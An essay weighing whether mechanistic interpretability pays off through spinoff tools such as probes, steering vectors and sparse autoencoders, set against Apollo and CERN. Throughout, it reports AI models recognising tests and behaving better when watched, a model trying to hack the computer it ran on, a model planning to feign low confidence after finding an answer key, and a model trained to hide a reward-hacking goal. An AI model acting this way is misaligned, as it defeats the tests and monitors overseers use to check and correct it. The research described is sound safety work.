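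In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post on a personal blog, Yogesh warned that if researchers who study a network's internals have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, they will stop learning how networks work, and only projects that improve a score will survive, whether or not they explain anything. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research*, from October 2026, takes the opposite view and favours trying to do useful things with models over collecting surprising facts about them. Its title compares the field's papers to a faintly flavoured sparkling water, and it reports that the policy researcher Stephen Casper considers interpretability one of the least effective ways to make AI safe.

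Yogesh's warning also applies to the spinoff defence. If funders judge an ambitious program by its by-products, researchers have a reason to work on those instead of the goal. NASA had less of this problem because everyone could see whether astronauts had reached the Moon, while interpretability has no agreed point at which it has succeeded.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as deception or a harmful request, from a network's internal activity. That activity consists of long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers record these numbers for many harmful and harmless requests, and a computer finds weights that separate the two groups.

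Suppose the list has three numbers and the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5. A request that produces the numbers 1, 0 and 2 scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and one that produces 0, 2 and 0 scores −2. The probe flags any score above zero. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the sum still takes very little extra computation because the network has already calculated the numbers.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos model behaved suspiciously well in situations designed to tempt it to cheat. *The Story So Far* (2026), Astral Codex Ten's overview of the field, reports that Anthropic used a probe on the model and found signs that the model recognised a test 8 to 17 percent of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a probe is trained only on examples its makers thought of.

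*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with other ways of detecting concepts in two of Google's smaller models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It examined two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method received 144 training examples per concept. The test included difficult cases in which a related word appeared with a different meaning.

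Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. One of the best methods, also one of the simplest, subtracts the average internal activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This gives a direction to check new texts against.

Researchers developed probes without the ambitious program. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described them in 2016, and others soon used them to find out what language models represent about grammar. Anthropic began trying to reverse-engineer language models only in 2021.

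### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that researchers add or remove to change its behaviour. The simplest way to make one is to write two prompts that differ in one concept, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract the network's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on the other. Adding a multiple of the result while the model runs pushes its output towards the concept, and subtracting it pushes the output away.

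Anthropic used a steering vector in 2025 while checking Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's five-person team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort, did not outperform it.

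The 8 percent is hard to interpret. The vector might also have encouraged bad behaviour directly, although Google DeepMind doubts that it did. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the team was looking for, so the result depended partly on which vector the researchers chose. With Mythos, suppressing recognition of tests only modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic also wrote less obvious tests, which Astral Codex Ten calls the definitive solution.

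For ordinary purposes, steering has to compete with simply telling the model what to do. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues gave each steered model ten instructions per concept. Another AI rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the researchers combined the ratings:

*score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the total zero. Steered answers often score low under this formula because pushing hard enough to bring in the concept can ruin the rest of the answer. Prompting scored best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). Of the methods that alter the model's internal activity, only a new one from the same researchers came close.

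*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* offers a reason for results like these: "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Ordinary training usually works well when people can easily produce and recognise the bad behaviour. It is harder to train a model not to recognise tests, because this requires tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, and those are difficult to write. Steering is therefore most useful for a fairly narrow set of problems.

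Steering does not require a complete explanation of the network. Google DeepMind describes the Sonnet project as work that interpretability researchers were best placed to do, although it was not interpretability because it aimed to control the model rather than explain it. The ambitious program may have contributed mainly by giving people practice in working with a network's internals. But as with CERN's trainees, other research might have trained them just as well.

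### Sparse autoencoders

Of the three tools, the sparse autoencoder owes the most to the ambitious program. Researchers had hoped that each unit in a language model would stand for one concept, but most units respond to a jumble of unrelated things, because a model represents far more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. Training adjusts it to make the following total as small as possible:

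*total = reconstruction error + λ × number of active features*

The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activity and a copy rebuilt from the features alone. λ sets how heavily the training penalises using many features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, often with an AI's help. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

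Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to study why Mythos sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found that features for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure were active. The obvious fix, suppressing the features for security risks and unsafe code, made the model more aggressive, apparently because those features had been helping it to hold back. The tool still gave Anthropic a plausible explanation of the behaviour.

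In the most elaborate trial, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

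This shows that access helps, but not how much of the help came from interpretability, because the three successful teams could also read the training data. Google DeepMind praised the exercise but noted that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, and a real hidden goal might leave no such documents.

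Sparse autoencoders have done worse in direct comparisons. Google DeepMind's team expected a probe built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary probe, but the ordinary probe did better in a test on harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model. The team published its negative results in March 2025 and gave the technique a lower priority.

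Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 labelled text datasets. They included conditions where readable features might help, such as very few examples, many wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. They asked whether adding probes based on sparse autoencoders would help a researcher who already had several ordinary ones. The added probes did better on some datasets but gave no consistent improvement overall.

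A commercial case is more favourable to the spinoff defence. In October 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire announced that it had helped the Japanese firm Rakuten deploy probes based on sparse autoencoders to detect personal information in text. Google DeepMind accepts the underlying research as a counterexample to its own results, but notes that the sparse autoencoder was outperformed when the text was only in English.

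Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defended steering with sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*, which appeared in May. They suspected that poor labels had caused the bad results in *AxBench*. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features whose activity matched the tags. They kept the best matches that also seemed likely to affect the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one separately. Prompting still worked better than steering, but on several forums steering came close to the results that *AxBench* reported for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

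The comparison favours sparse autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the concepts that their features represented best. Their method also needs labelled examples, and a sparse autoencoder's main attraction is that it finds features without them. Someone who has labelled examples can make a steering vector directly from them.

Google DeepMind's verdict is probably the fairest. Its team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that show whether a model knows any facts about a person or place. A researcher who already knows what to look for does better with a simpler tool. The basic technique predates the ambitious program: it came from signal processing, and Andrew Ng taught it in 2011. But researchers who wanted to reverse-engineer language models adapted it and paid to make it work on large ones. Of the three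 tools, it is the closest to a strict spinoff, but it has the weakest record against simple alternatives.

### How the case differs from big science

Spinoffs from Apollo or CERN usually needed a buyer in another industry, but AI companies use interpretability tools themselves. This is an advantage, as it was when the Air Force and NASA needed integrated circuits for their own equipment. But it also means that most reports of success come from companies that developed the tools and sell the models. Anthropic has also published its failures, including the suppressed safety features in Mythos, which makes its record more informative than NASA's catalogue.

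If companies benefit from interpretability tools, they have a reason to pay for them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that have to explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending. Government money is easier to justify for tools that mainly protect other people, because a company bears only part of the damage its model causes.

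Interpretability is also cheap by the standards of big science. Astral Codex Ten says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field during its early boom. Even $100 million would be less than 1/3,000 of Apollo's cost in today's money. Wu and colleagues spent less than $0.00006 on each generated example, so 72,000 examples, enough for 500 concepts, would cost less than five dollars. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their experiment for most forums within a day on a single server. A program this cheap does not need large returns to cover its costs, though AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* accuses the field of "High Investment, No Returns".

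Skilled people are scarcer than money. Amodei wrote that the field needed many more independent and academic researchers, and the team behind the Sonnet result had only five members. Most of what the program gives up is probably the other work these people could do, much as Alvin Weinberg feared that particle physics would draw talent away from other fields. A researcher who spends five years on a complete account of a small model isn't building better tests for large ones during that time.

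The by-products can also serve the same purpose as the goal. A probe that detects deception makes AI safer, which is the main reason many people want to understand neural networks, whereas a better heart sensor does nothing to get astronauts to the Moon. Supporters should not count a deception probe twice, as a spinoff and as progress towards the mission. Some uses are further from the goal and easier to classify. Goodfire reported in January 2026 that it had used interpretability to identify a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease, which would be a spinoff in the ordinary sense.

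A shared purpose makes direct funding more attractive. A government that wanted heart sensors could not be sure a medical laboratory would think of NASA's design, but a funder who wants safer AI already knows that probes are useful and can pay people to improve them. Google DeepMind's team has in effect made this choice in how it spends its own time.

Some useful tools also do little to advance the goal. Anthropic has trained one AI to translate another's internal activity into plain English. When Mythos came across an answer key during a test, the translation indicated that Mythos planned to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. Such translations could be very valuable for catching cheats. But the translator is itself a network that nobody fully understands, and Yogesh quotes Anthropic's warning that it could "describe structure that is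 not actually present".

Using a tool carelessly can make the goal harder to reach. If a company trains a model to avoid setting off a deception probe, the training may move the signs of deception to a part of the network that the probe does not check. A reader of Gao's essay argued that complete understanding would hold up better, because researchers could find and fix the cause of the problem. That is a good reason to want the ambitious program to succeed, but it is based on the value of the program's mission rather than its spinoffs.

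### Could the by-products speed up AI?

A tool that shows how a model works may help people build a stronger one. A funder who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would count this by-product as a harm, so the spinoff value in the decision rule could be negative. The critics of particle physics complained of wasted money and talent but had no equivalent objection.

The best evidence for the spinoff defence comes from Potts, who was trying to show that the field is useful. Researchers studying language models discovered induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ms Alvarez" appeared earlier in a text and "Ms" comes up again, an induction head makes "Alvarez" more likely. Potts says that this discovery led to better state space models, such as H3 and BASED, an alternative design that can process long texts with less computation. He also says that careful study of how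 models track word order helped them handle much longer documents. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus built a better image classifier after using a method for seeing what an existing one responded to.

Safety is hard to separate from performance in more recent work. In February 2026 Goodfire described using a model's internal features as training rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model that hallucinates less is safer, but also more useful and easier to sell.

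One reply is that interpretability has made little difference to the overall pace of AI progress. Potts was responding to a common view that it had played no prominent part in AI's major advances. Some of his examples count as interpretability only under a broad definition that includes almost any careful study of how a network behaves. AI companies also have many people working directly on performance, who would probably have found most of the same improvements before long. A harmful by-product that would have come anyway does little extra harm, by the same reasoning that applies to NASA's inventions.

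This reply weakens the spinoff defence. A supporter can't take full credit for better models when arguing that the field is useful and then call its influence negligible when someone raises the danger. It is more consistent to argue that researchers can choose subjects that help safety more than performance. Work on detecting deception should do this, while a general account of how models learn could easily do the reverse. The ambitious program is more exposed to the objection because it aims to explain everything.

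Interpretability research might be worth doing even if it accelerates AI development. If a discovery brought powerful AI one month closer and a reliable way of checking it six months closer, safety researchers would gain five months. Nobody has measured either effect, so people's views on this mostly reflect how much they expect from interpretability.

### If powerful AI arrives first

Interpretability may have a deadline, whereas fusion researchers could miss one target date after another and still deliver something valuable. In 2025 Amodei forecast that his medical scan for AI models would take five to ten years, which puts it between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they arrive that soon and his forecast for the scan is right, the scan will be at least three years late.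 Anthropic also set a nearer target of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

The problem seems to be growing quickly. Google DeepMind's team notes that before 2025 researchers had discussed models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but had seen only minor examples. By the end of that year, this behaviour had undermined a leading company's safety checks. In 2026 critics accused OpenAI of designing GPT-6 in a way that weakened its written reasoning, which people read to monitor the model. Some suggested that interpretability could be used instead, but Astral Codex Ten reports that experts in the field said it was not good enough yet, and describes the current tools as "enough to help around the edges, but not a solution".

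A calculation shows how a deadline changes the balance. Suppose a complete explanation would take ten years and be worth 100 units, and useful tools would be ready in two years and be worth 10. Suppose too that anything finished after powerful AI arrives is worth nothing. The table shows the expected value of each for different yearly chances that powerful AI arrives.

| | No deadline | 15 percent a year | 30 percent a year |
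|---|---|---|---|
| Complete explanation | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| Early tools | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 110 | 27 | 8 |
| Early tools' share | 9% | 27% | 63% |

A shorter deadline strengthens the case for funding tools directly more than it strengthens the case for the program. The early tools become a larger share of the program's value, which makes the spinoff defence more important. But the program's total value falls sharply, and a funder can get the tools without paying for the program. If the deadline has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year, a team that worked only on tools would need to produce just 60 percent more of them, by value, than the ambitious program does to match everything that program could be expected to deliver.

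Late results would have some value, because people will still want to understand AI systems after powerful ones exist, provided that nothing disastrous has happened. The reader who defended Gao's essay thought that current approaches could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. AI could do much of the research, which might shorten the wait considerably. Today's ambitious work would then be valuable if it gave those systems good methods and tests to start from, but much less so if they could repeat it all in a few weeks.

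Early tools may not last long either. Gao thinks many practical methods are certain to stop working eventually, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. If he is right, directly funded researchers will have to keep replacing their tools, and some replacements may depend on discoveries that no practical project would have looked for. A funder who cares mainly about the next few years could still put most of the money into tools and have a few people work on complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team has changed direction but still wants the field to keep some researchers on that work.
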